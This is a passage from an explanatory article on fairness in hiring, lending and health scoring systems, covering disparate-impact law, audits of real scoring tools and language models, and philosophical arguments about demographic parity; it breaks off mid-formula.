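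The choice of metric matters only if employers commission audits, and official reviews suggest that the city has done little to check whether they do. A December 2025 audit by New York State's comptroller found that the city department enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints in two years, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Complaints are also a poor way to find a gap in selection rates, because applicants see neither the scores nor who else was rejected.

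### Limits on the remedy

Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs, or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to close a gap between groups.

Congress passed Section 106 in response to a practice of the US Employment Service, which refers jobseekers to employers. During the 1980s, the Service reported aptitude test results as percentiles within each candidate's own racial or ethnic group. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in every group, so the reported scores had strong demographic parity by construction. Section 106 prohibits this method, which is the most direct way to achieve such parity.

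In the original job test, group A has a mean of 50 and group B a mean of 47. Using each group's mean as its cut-off would select half of each group, but Section 106 forbids separate cut-offs for different groups. The employer could lower the cut-off to 40 for everyone, which would raise the impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.90, but about 80% of candidates would then pass.

It is less clear how section 106 applies to machine learning. The statute doesn't define an employment-related test, so lawyers can argue about whether a score computed from a CV is one. A correction that changes a candidate's score or cut-off based on their group looks most like the practice Congress banned. A model that uses group labels only during training and then scores everyone by the same formula is easier to defend under section 106, but an employer might still face a claim of intentional discrimination.

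*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how such a claim can arise. White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself racial discrimination. Before discarding results for this reason, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact. A ratio below 0.8 is not enough, because liability also depends on whether the exam is job-related and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

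The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, lowering the cut-off for everyone could be unlawful if the employer did it to help one group. Yet the Guidelines tell employers to look for other ways of using a test that have as little adverse impact as possible, and a different cut-off for everyone is an obvious one. An employer is safer under either view if it documents job-performance reasons for a change before it sees any results by group.

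### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC then took down its 2023 advice on checking AI hiring tools for adverse impact. The agency also ordered its staff to close pending complaints that alleged only disparate impact, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* (2025). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

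The Office of Legal Counsel then issued its opinion on June 9, 2026, calling the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional. It mainly argued that almost every job requirement affects some group more than others, so employers who fear liability will start choosing people by race to even out selection rates. It also objected to the paperwork, since one kind of validation study has 34 "essential" documentation requirements. The office reads Title VII as treating unequal selection rates only as evidence that the employer probably meant to discriminate. Under that reading, an employer would need only a rational business purpose for a test, and the person suing would have to prove that an equally effective alternative exists.

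This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Court said that a lack of discriminatory intent does not excuse a test that works as a barrier. The opinion responds that courts should read the statute narrowly to avoid a conflict with the Constitution. Former EEOC officials argued in a July 1 rebuttal that the opinion is legally flawed and could mislead employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. Courts don't have to follow the opinion, and Crowell & Moring advises employers that they can still face liability for disparate impact.

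Federal agencies are moving to remove the four-fifths rule from regulation. The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed the Guidelines from its hiring rules. The EEOC's published plans projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review by October. Until a rescission takes effect, employers must still keep records of selection by sex, race and ethnicity. On June 24, two weeks after the opinion, a White House office renewed the approval for this record-keeping through June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026).

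Disparate impact would remain part of Title VII after rescission, because only Congress can amend the statute. Workers could still sue, and judges could still compare selection rates at the cut-off, with or without the 0.8 limit. But workers would have to find the gap in rates without an agency to investigate for them.

Credit has followed a similar course. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long included an "effects test" for lending practices that disadvantage a protected group. In July 2025 the regulator of national banks told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed deleting the test from Regulation B. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices many lenders that aren't banks, has also given up such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination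 Cases*. Mortgage lenders can also face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court held in 2015, but the person suing must identify the policy that caused the statistical gap.

### State laws and the EU

Illinois and California have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also prohibits them from using postcodes as a proxy for such a group. The law doesn't specify a metric or a point in the score distribution. California's rules on automated employment decisions, in force since October 2025, also cover discriminatory effects. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years, and their testing for bias, or failure to test, is relevant evidence in a case. An employer in either state therefore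 still has good reason to measure the gap at its own cut-off, whatever happens to the federal Guidelines.

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups and doesn't specify the scores at which to measure it, so a developer could meet these duties by comparing groups across the whole distribution or at a likely cut-off.

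These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems such as hiring and credit tools, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU's older equality laws already prohibit *indirect discrimination*, a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage" without adequate justification. These laws have no equivalent of the 0.8 limit, and courts decide case by case which comparison shows a disadvantage.

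## What audits of scoring systems in use have found

Most scoring systems are proprietary, and outsiders rarely see both the scores and what happened to the people scored. Researchers and journalists have had close to that access in four cases: a US score for allocating extra medical care, Scotland's score for emergency hospital admissions, a welfare-fraud score in Amsterdam, and hiring scores based on computer games. Audits of language models that score job applicants mostly use invented résumés instead.

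### A US score for extra care

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial score that health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex conditions extra nursing and more appointments, so selection is a benefit. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrolment. For patients who scored above the 55th, their own doctor received a prompt to consider enrolling them.

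The data cover 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, with each patient's year counted as a separate record. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of these records but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. If that percentile marks off the top 3% of this sample, the selection rates were about 4.5% for Black patients and 2.8% for White patients. The impact ratio for White patients is then 0.63, which under the four-fifths rule would indicate that the score disadvantaged White patients.

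Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of care, and Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including practical barriers to reaching a doctor and lower trust in the health system. The score was well calibrated for cost: in the top 5%, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But it was badly calibrated for illness, which is closer to what the programme was meant to treat.

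To estimate the effect on selection, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The selection rates in this table follow from the shares they report:

| How the top 3% is chosen | Black share of those selected | Rate, Black patients | Rate, White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 17.7% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
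| Equal selection rates | 11.9% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Equal illness at the margin | 46.5% | 11.7% | 1.8% |

Equal selection rates would have cut the number of Black patients selected by a third, although Black patients were already selected too rarely for how ill they were. No real score could probably reach the simulation's 46.5%, because the simulation uses the conditions patients turned out to have. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% with a model that predicted cost and 26.7% with one that predicted chronic conditions.

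Comparing scores across the whole range would also have missed this problem, as comparing selection rates did. The average score was at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for White patients, which looks close to parity. The paper also plots the Black share of patients above each percentile, from which a reader can work out both groups' selection rates at any cut-off. Even a complete comparison of score distributions could not have exposed the bias, because the evidence for it is in the patients' health records.

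Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and by the paper's test the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. At the same score, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients under the original version and 7,758 more under the new one, a reduction of 84%. The fix changed what the model predicted but did not impose parity or give the model patients' race.

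### Scotland's score for emergency admissions

SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year, as a percentage from 1 to 99. Public Health Scotland calculates the scores every month for about 80% of the population. Family doctors can look up their patients' scores and may offer high-risk patients closer follow-up, according to *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024). Being selected is again a benefit, but a high score does not automatically trigger any action.

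*Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) analysed the third version of the score, in national use since 2012, with data on 4.3 million people. It plotted the cumulative distribution of scores for each group over the whole range. The curves were close together for men and women, for urban and rural residents, and for mainland and island residents. People over 65 had much higher scores than people under 25, and people in the most deprived fifth of areas had higher scores than those in the least deprived fifth.

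There was also a difference between white and non-white people, but it largely disappeared when Thoma and colleagues compared people with similar records of hospital visits and prescriptions. The comparison by ethnicity is their least reliable, because 11.5% of people had no recorded ethnicity, and those people were about 62 years old on average, some 20 years older than the rest.

Health authorities have at times paid doctors to review patients who score between 40 and 60, hoping to find people the practice didn't already know were at high risk. This action region is unusual because it has an upper limit, so a group with more people above 40 can have fewer in the band if enough of them score above 60. Plots of the whole distribution contain the information needed to check this, unlike a selection rate at a single cut-off. But the paper's text gives no rates at 40 or 60, and a KS distance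 or W₁ would mostly reflect lower scores if, as seems likely, most people are at low risk. The audit clearly shows that scores differ by age and deprivation, but not how large the gap in reviews was.

The score was generally well calibrated, but its error rates differed between groups. For instance, among people below a given cut-off, a larger share of the over-65s went on to have an emergency admission or die. This can happen with a calibrated score because the share of people below a cut-off who have the outcome equals their average score, which can differ between groups. If the older people below a cut-off of 10% averaged 7% and the younger ones 3%, doctors who ignored everyone below the cut-off would miss the outcome in 7% of those older people and 3% of the younger ones.

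Thoma and colleagues argue against changing the score to remove such differences, because it would then predict admissions less well. They recommend one cut-off for everyone when a doctor wants to find the patients most likely to have an emergency admission. Parity by age would be an odd goal here, since reviewing equal shares of the over-65s and the under-25s would mean passing over older patients for younger ones at much lower risk.

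Their defence of the score holds for predicting admissions, but an admission is also only a proxy for need. Two patients with a 50% risk of admission may differ greatly in how much a doctor could do to prevent it. Among people admitted after scoring below 10, the most common recorded reason was accidents and other external causes, which were especially over-represented among men and people in the most deprived areas. The study didn't examine which patients received extra care, so it can't show whether people with equal need were treated equally.

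The audit led to no recommended change in the score. Thoma and colleagues published an online tool that lets doctors and patients explore the results by group. A fourth version of SPARRA, described in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024), was already on its way to national use and was more accurate and better calibrated than earlier versions.

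### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud score

Amsterdam's Smart Check scored welfare applications by how likely they were to merit investigation. Those scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. Selection was a burden even for people whose applications the city later approved. The 15 facts the model used about each applicant did not include nationality, sex or ethnic background. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025) examines the model and its results. The city had tried to make the system fair and cooperated with the journalists.

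Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The selection-rate gap is 18.5 percentage points. The base rates can be calculated from the second and third rows. Among Dutch applicants, 13.7% of the total equals 25.9% of those with nothing to investigate, so about 53% had nothing to investigate and 47% merited investigation. The same calculation gives 60% for non-Dutch applicants.

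This difference in base rates accounts for little of the gap. Had the model flagged non-Dutch applicants at the same rates as Dutch applicants with the same true outcome, it would have flagged about 37% of them, only 2 points more than the Dutch rate. (The "true outcome" here is a caseworker's judgement. The city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation, so they may themselves be biased.)

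Even with equal selection rates, innocent non-Dutch applicants would have been more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch applicants. If the model had flagged 40% of each group, with the same share of wrong flags as before, then among applicants with nothing to investigate it would have flagged about 33% of the non-Dutch and 30% of the Dutch.

The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row of the table, reasoning that the burden of wrongful investigation should be spread evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city retrained the model on past cases, giving more weight to Western applicants who had merited investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight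 to the other two groups. In tests on applications from 2021 and 2022, most of the gap by nationality disappeared. However, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

From June to August 2023, the city used the retrained model on all incoming applications. The bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Chance may account for part of this, since the pilot lasted only three months and the percentages were published without margins of error. The model was also supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and it was barely better than the old process at finding applications that merited investigation. The city shelved it in November 2023.

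Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the past cases used for training had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but nobody outside the city can tell how it would have affected the gap. Data-protection law prevented the city from releasing individual scores, so it released only each group's counts at the existing threshold. Based on these counts, the KS distance between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants was at least 0.185 for the original model, so that measure would have revealed the disparity. The mean gap and W₁ can't be calculated from them. Counts at several thresholds would have been far more informative and protected applicants' privacy about as well.

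### Hiring scores based on games

The hiring company pymetrics scored job applicants from 0 to 1 on how they played online games. Employers usually rejected applicants who scored below 0.5, and some also divided those above it into tiers. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022.

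Across all positions, the selection rates were 58.3% for White, 56.8% for Hispanic, 53.3% for Asian and 52.5% for Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, well above the four-fifths limit. But pymetrics built different models for different jobs. Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately and found that 10.6% had an impact ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a difference that was statistically significant even after correction for multiple tests. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. If both groups had been recommended for these positions at the rate of the most-selected group, about 11,500 more Black and 29,300 more Asian applications would have gone forward.

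Whole-range measures would probably have had the same weakness if an auditor had pooled the positions, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel. The KS distance would have shown the problem if measured separately for each position. With a highest selection rate of 58%, an impact ratio below 0.8 means a gap of at least 11.6 percentage points, and the KS distance is at least as large as that gap. Bommasani and colleagues had the individual scores but report results only at 0.5, so the size of the gaps is unclear for employers who looked mainly at a "highly recommended" tier.

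The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they couldn't tell whether equally capable applicants received similar scores. Data on race was also missing for about 60% of applicants. They report no change to the models in response to the findings. They mainly recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position, which the guidance on New York's Local Law 144 does not require.

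### Language models that score applicants

Most audits of language models give the model résumés that differ only in a name or some other sign of group membership. Any consistent gap between groups therefore means the model treats equally qualified candidates differently. These tests can't measure the total gap an employer would see, because that gap also depends on how real applicants' résumés differ.

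An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5, now several generations old, score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. Black men scored only 0.30 points lower on average than White men with similar résumés, but they were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of candidates reached. On a 100-point scale, a 0.30-point difference in mean scores equals an average selection-rate gap of 0.30 percentage points over all thresholds, so the gap at 80 was nearly five times the average. It was still modest as a ratio, with Black men passing at roughly 0.96 times the rate of White men. The overall difference between Black and White candidates was only 0.07 points, because Black women scored 0.38 points higher than White men, which offset the lower scores of Black men.

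The direction of bias has since changed in many models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested whether 14 models would advance each candidate to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a typically Black or White name. GPT-3.5 advanced candidates with White names 2.1 percentage points more often. Every model released since 2024 showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.0 points in favour of Black names. Most of the newer models also favoured women. The models gave yes-or-no answers, so there are no score distributions to compare.

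Gao and colleagues' finding doesn't fit well with a 2025 version of An and colleagues' study, which covered several models, including GPT-4o. According to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the leading models in that study favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues report a single racial gap for each model, with men and women combined, so an advantage for Black women could be hiding a disadvantage for Black men. The two studies also used different models, names and instructions.

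Other studies look at which groups get the highest scores. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, removed names from résumés written for jobs in Singapore and added languages, hobbies and volunteering typical of different groups. For each of 100 jobs, 18 models scored 41 equally qualified versions, and the researchers recorded how often each group had a résumé with the highest score. The models tended to favour signs of being a Chinese or Caucasian man. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that any common effect of ethnicity on average scores was below 0.13 points out of 100. Its estimates of how often each group reached the top score were too uncertain to show whether the groups differed, and the order of the groups changed from model to model.

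The method of selection may also matter. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that Arabic and feminine-sounding names had more influence when Gemini 2.0 ranked similar candidates against each other than when it scored each one separately. An employer that asks a model for a ranking should therefore audit the rankings and not rely on tests of the scores.

Some unequal treatment does not show up in any comparison between groups. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) used four models to generate nearly a million résumé summaries, changing only the candidate's name. The average tone was almost the same for every group, but in a small share of cases the name noticeably changed how the model described the candidate's fit for the job. These changes affected simulated hiring decisions without consistently favouring any group. In such a system, selection rates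 and whole score distributions could match perfectly across groups even though one candidate gets an interview and another with the same résumé does not. To detect this, an auditor has to change the name on the same résumé and count how often the decision changes.

Real applicants can produce much larger gaps than these experiments. A hiring vendor's study, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), reports impact ratios by race of 0.77 for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and at least 0.96 for the vendor's own product. The vendor had an interest in that result, and the margins of error for the two language models include 0.8. But the figures are plausible even for a model that ignores names, because real résumés also differ in education and work history. An employer therefore needs to swap names to test whether the model treats equal candidates alike, and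 also to measure selection rates among its own applicants.

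## Is unequal selection unfair? Arguments for and against parity

Suppose an employer swaps the names on résumés and finds that its model treats otherwise identical candidates the same, yet the model still selects a smaller share of one group's real applicants. Some people would call that gap unfair in itself. Others would say the employer has wronged nobody, because the applicants differ. The two sides may disagree about facts, such as whether the model predicts the right thing, or about what the employer owes to people the model predicts will do badly.

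### A perfect predictor violates parity

Two groups of 100 people apply for loans. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 40 would. A lender that knew who would repay would lend to exactly those people, so its selection rates would be 60% and 40%, an impact ratio of 0.67. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, use this kind of case against demographic parity. They assume that a decision matching everyone's true outcome can hardly be discriminatory. Because parity rules out that decision whenever base rates differ, they reject parity as a definition of fairness.

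If the lender keeps to 100 loans but gives 50 to each group, it refuses 10 members of group A who would repay and funds 10 members of group B who will default. It could also choose a different rate, since parity requires equal selection rates but doesn't say how high they should be. This table assumes that a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default costs it 6:

| Policy | Loans to A | Loans to B | Refused but would repay | Funded but default | Profit |
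|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Parity at 40% | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Parity at 50% | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Parity at 60% | 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 | −20 |

A lender that had to satisfy parity and wanted to maximize profit would choose 40%. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, because it takes loans away from 20 people in group A and gives nothing to group B.

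Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost with 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender that profits from a loan only if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and compared the profit under several rules with the most it could earn. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of that maximum and parity kept 69.8%. Equalized odds kept 80.2%. *Equal opportunity*, which requires equal selection rates only among people who would repay, kept 92.8%. Under the single cut-off, Black applicants who would not default had a much harder time getting a loan than others who would not default. Under parity they had an easier time. (The data count a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than default on one new loan, so the figures don't show what parity would cost a real bank.)

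Tim Räz re-examined such objections in *Group Fairness: Independence Revisited* (2021) and found the case against parity rather weak. One natural reply to the objections is that fairness costs the lender some profit, and that this loss doesn't show parity is the wrong account of fairness. That is a fair answer to the lender but a weaker one to the 10 people in group A who would have repaid and got no loan. A defender of parity has to tell them either that the repayment records are misleading or that something besides repayment matters.

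### When the records are biased

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian took the first route in 2016. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) explain and extend their framework in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*. Suppose an employer wants to know how good applicants are at selling, but sees only CVs and interviews. On the "what you see is what you get" worldview, CVs reflect ability about equally well in every group, so a difference between groups' CVs reflects a real difference in ability. On the "we're all equal" worldview, the groups have the same abilities, so a difference between their CVs must come from the measurement. Parity treats equally able people differently if the first worldview is right, and corrects the measurement if the second is.

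In the loan example, the second worldview might mean that 60 people in each group would repay, but the lender's records wrongly count 20 of the 60 in group B as defaulters. A model that matched the records perfectly would refuse those 20 good borrowers. Lending to the 60 people in each group who would repay would be both accurate and equal.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell make a related argument in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021). They call a criterion "bias preserving" if a model that reproduces its labels perfectly will always satisfy it. Equalized odds is bias preserving, but parity isn't, since such a model can violate it. Hardt and colleagues count this against parity, but in this argument it is an advantage, because a criterion that is always satisfied by reproducing the labels can't be used to detect what is wrong with them.

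If records are biased, the recorded gap between groups is wrong, but this supports parity only if the true gap is zero. In the US score for extra medical care, cost records understated how ill Black patients were. Equal selection rates would have made things worse, because Black patients needed the programme more.

A different problem arises when qualified people are missing from the applicant pool. Suppose two groups of 100 each contain 50 qualified people, but a recruiter discourages 25 of group B's qualified members from applying. Of the 75 who remain, 25 are qualified, so correct decisions would select 50% of group A and 33% of group B. *How to be fair?* (2024) proves a general version of this result: if selection bias harms one group and not the other, a gap remains even after a model recovers the original fair decisions. Imposing parity on this pool would mean hiring 12 or 13 unqualified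 people from group B or turning away qualified people from group A, and neither would help the 25 who never applied.

### When the difference is real but unjust

Reuben Binns, whom Hertweck and colleagues discuss, gives two reasons why women might have worse repayment records than men. Lenders may have been more lenient with men who paid late, which is a measurement problem. Or women may more often be single parents, which makes repaying harder. In the second case the records are accurate, but some would say that women shouldn't be disadvantaged by the way society divides childcare.

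To cover such cases, Hertweck and colleagues distinguish people's potential at birth from the abilities they have by the time they apply. They call whatever comes between the two "life's bias", which includes the quality of people's schools and whether they could afford an unpaid internship. The natural moral rule is then that a decision maker should impose parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and either the measurement is biased or life's bias is unjust. This rule rests on the idea that people aren't responsible for circumstances they didn't choose and shouldn't be worse off because of them.

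The rule depends on a theory of which inequalities are unjust, and philosophers disagree about the right theory. Luck egalitarians object to any inequality that people aren't responsible for. John Rawls accepted some inequalities that arise from natural talent, as long as social class doesn't cause them and they benefit the worst-off. Some philosophers think it is never unjust for parents to give their children an advantage by reading them bedtime stories. If reading to children is more common in some cultures than in others, then on that view groups can differ in ability without injustice.

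Hertweck and colleagues ultimately reject the rule. They offer counterexamples and conclude that knowing whether the differences between groups are just does not settle whether to impose parity. One possible reason, in the case of loans, is that a loan someone can't repay won't compensate them, even if injustice explains why they can't repay it. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) is more sceptical and argues that theories of justice don't provide a sufficient basis for group fairness.

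### When nobody observes the outcome

Parity also has the practical advantage of needing no outcome labels, which are often scarce, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) points out. They are usually scarcest for the people a system rejects. A lender, for example, learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the people it refused would have repaid.

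Suppose the lender approved 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B, and all 80 repaid. The selection-rate gap is 20 points. To check equal opportunity, an auditor would also need to know how many of the 70 rejected applicants in group B would have repaid, which the lender's records don't show. If none would have, the lender approved all of the group's good borrowers, but if all would have, it approved only 30% of them.

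This is a good reason to measure parity first, but not to treat it as the goal. A lender can also observe some of the missing outcomes by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse.

### Selecting the wrong people

Dwork and colleagues objected that a decision maker can satisfy parity while treating individuals terribly. In the loan example, a hostile lender could approve 50 good borrowers in group A and 50 future defaulters in group B. The selection rates would be equal, and the lender could later cite the defaults as a reason to stop lending to group B. Dwork and colleagues report that firms whose auditors count minority interviews apparently do something similar, inviting enough minority candidates but taking less care to invite the best ones.

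It can also happen without malice. Suppose the most talented students in one culture go into engineering and those in another go into finance. An employer that looks for economics graduates in both may hire equal shares and still miss the first group's best people. Hardt and colleagues add that a model with little training data about a group may choose poorly among its members. *Machine learning fairness notions* notes that people can game several fairness criteria, and parity particularly easily.

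These cases show that parity isn't enough for fairness, but fairness may still sometimes require it. A regulator could require equal selection rates and also check outcomes for the people selected from each group.

Treating similar individuals similarly isn't enough either, as another of Dwork and colleagues' examples shows. A minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. A company shows one advertisement to people with low scores and a better offer to people with high scores. The company could replace the first advertisement with a deliberately off-putting message. It would still treat people with similar scores alike, but it would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, which a parity requirement would rule out.

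For cases where parity matters, Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action". The decision maker equalises outcomes between the groups but treats similar people within each group similarly, which prevents it from deliberately picking unsuitable members of a group. One justification for equalising outcomes is that the measure of similarity may miss potential that people never had the resources to develop.

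### One threshold for everyone

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel defended a different standard in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). As Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Dynamic fairness*, the decision maker estimates each person's risk and then applies the same threshold to everyone. Parity usually conflicts with this. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, confirm that the best compromises between a decision maker's goals and group fairness generally use a different threshold for each group. A lender might then approve someone in group B with a 75% chance of repaying and refuse someone in group A with an 80% chance, who can reasonably ask why. Charpentier points out that the legal right to equal treatment belongs to each person as an individual, not as a member of a group.

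However, a common threshold is only as fair as the scores. In the earlier example with employers' references, the scores were calibrated, but a common threshold of 0.7 excluded everyone in group B. The references were less informative about that group, so its qualified applicants had no way to show that they were qualified.

The meaning of "the same standard" is also unclear when group membership helps to predict the outcome. The most accurate estimate of someone's risk may then use their group, which economists call *statistical discrimination*. Charpentier quotes the economist Gary Becker, who defended profiling at airports as effective while admitting it is unfair to the many innocent people it singles out. Anyone who defends a single threshold but objects to such profiling must accept that fairness requires more than accurate risk estimates and a common threshold.

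Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that fairness can't require parity. He imagines people who each hold a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm that predicts heads when the chance is above one half. In one version, 12 of the 20 people in room A have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have 60% coins and 10 have 40% coins. On average, 10 coins will land heads in each room, but the algorithm predicts heads for 60% of room A and 50% of room B, which violates parity. It also violates equalized odds, because it correctly identifies 90% of the heads in room A and only 60% in room B.

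Nobody would call this algorithm unfair, since it uses each coin's true chance of landing heads and ignores which room the coin is in. Hedden concludes that, of the common statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness. This is hard to fault as an argument about prediction. But when a prediction decides who gets a job, the reasons for wanting parity are usually about why people's chances differ or who should get the job. Hedden's example deliberately leaves these out, since the coins have no history and nobody in either room needs heads. Räz, by contrast, argues that parity has a distinctive role in thinking about fairness and that decision makers have to balance it against other criteria.

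### Why the criteria conflict

When base rates differ, no useful system can satisfy both parity and equalized odds. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR the selection rate among people who have the outcome, and FPR the selection rate among those who don't. Then

selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, so subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

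selection-rate gap = (TPR − FPR) × (p_a − p_b)

The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the system selects people with and without the outcome at the same rate. With base rates of 60% and 40%, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, the gap is 12 percentage points.

Calibration conflicts with strong parity for a simpler reason. A group's mean calibrated score equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates can't have the same distribution of scores. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, study the corresponding requirement for decisions, *predictive parity*: the selected people must have the outcome equally often in every group, and so must the rejected people. If r is the selection rate,

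p = r × (share of selected people with the outcome) + (1 − r) × (share of rejected people with the outcome)

If the shares and r are the same in two groups, p must be the same too, so weak parity and predictive parity are also incompatible when base rates differ.

Equal base rates don't guarantee agreement either. With a threshold of 0.5, the employer in the example with references selects half of each group, but 80% of those selected from group A are qualified, compared with only 60% of those from group B. Benger and Ligett note that applying one threshold to calibrated scores generally violates predictive parity, even if the scores are the true probabilities.

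A similar conflict arises in insurance. Under *actuarial fairness*, everyone pays a premium equal to their own expected cost. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that a group with lower average risk then pays less on average, which violates parity. Charging everyone the same premium satisfies parity but makes low-risk customers subsidise the rest.

### Does parity help the disadvantaged group?

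Many people support parity because they expect it to benefit the group with the lower selection rate. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, tested this with a model of lending in which a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. In their simulations, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150. A loan to someone who repays with probability p therefore changes their score, on average, by

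75p − 150(1 − p)

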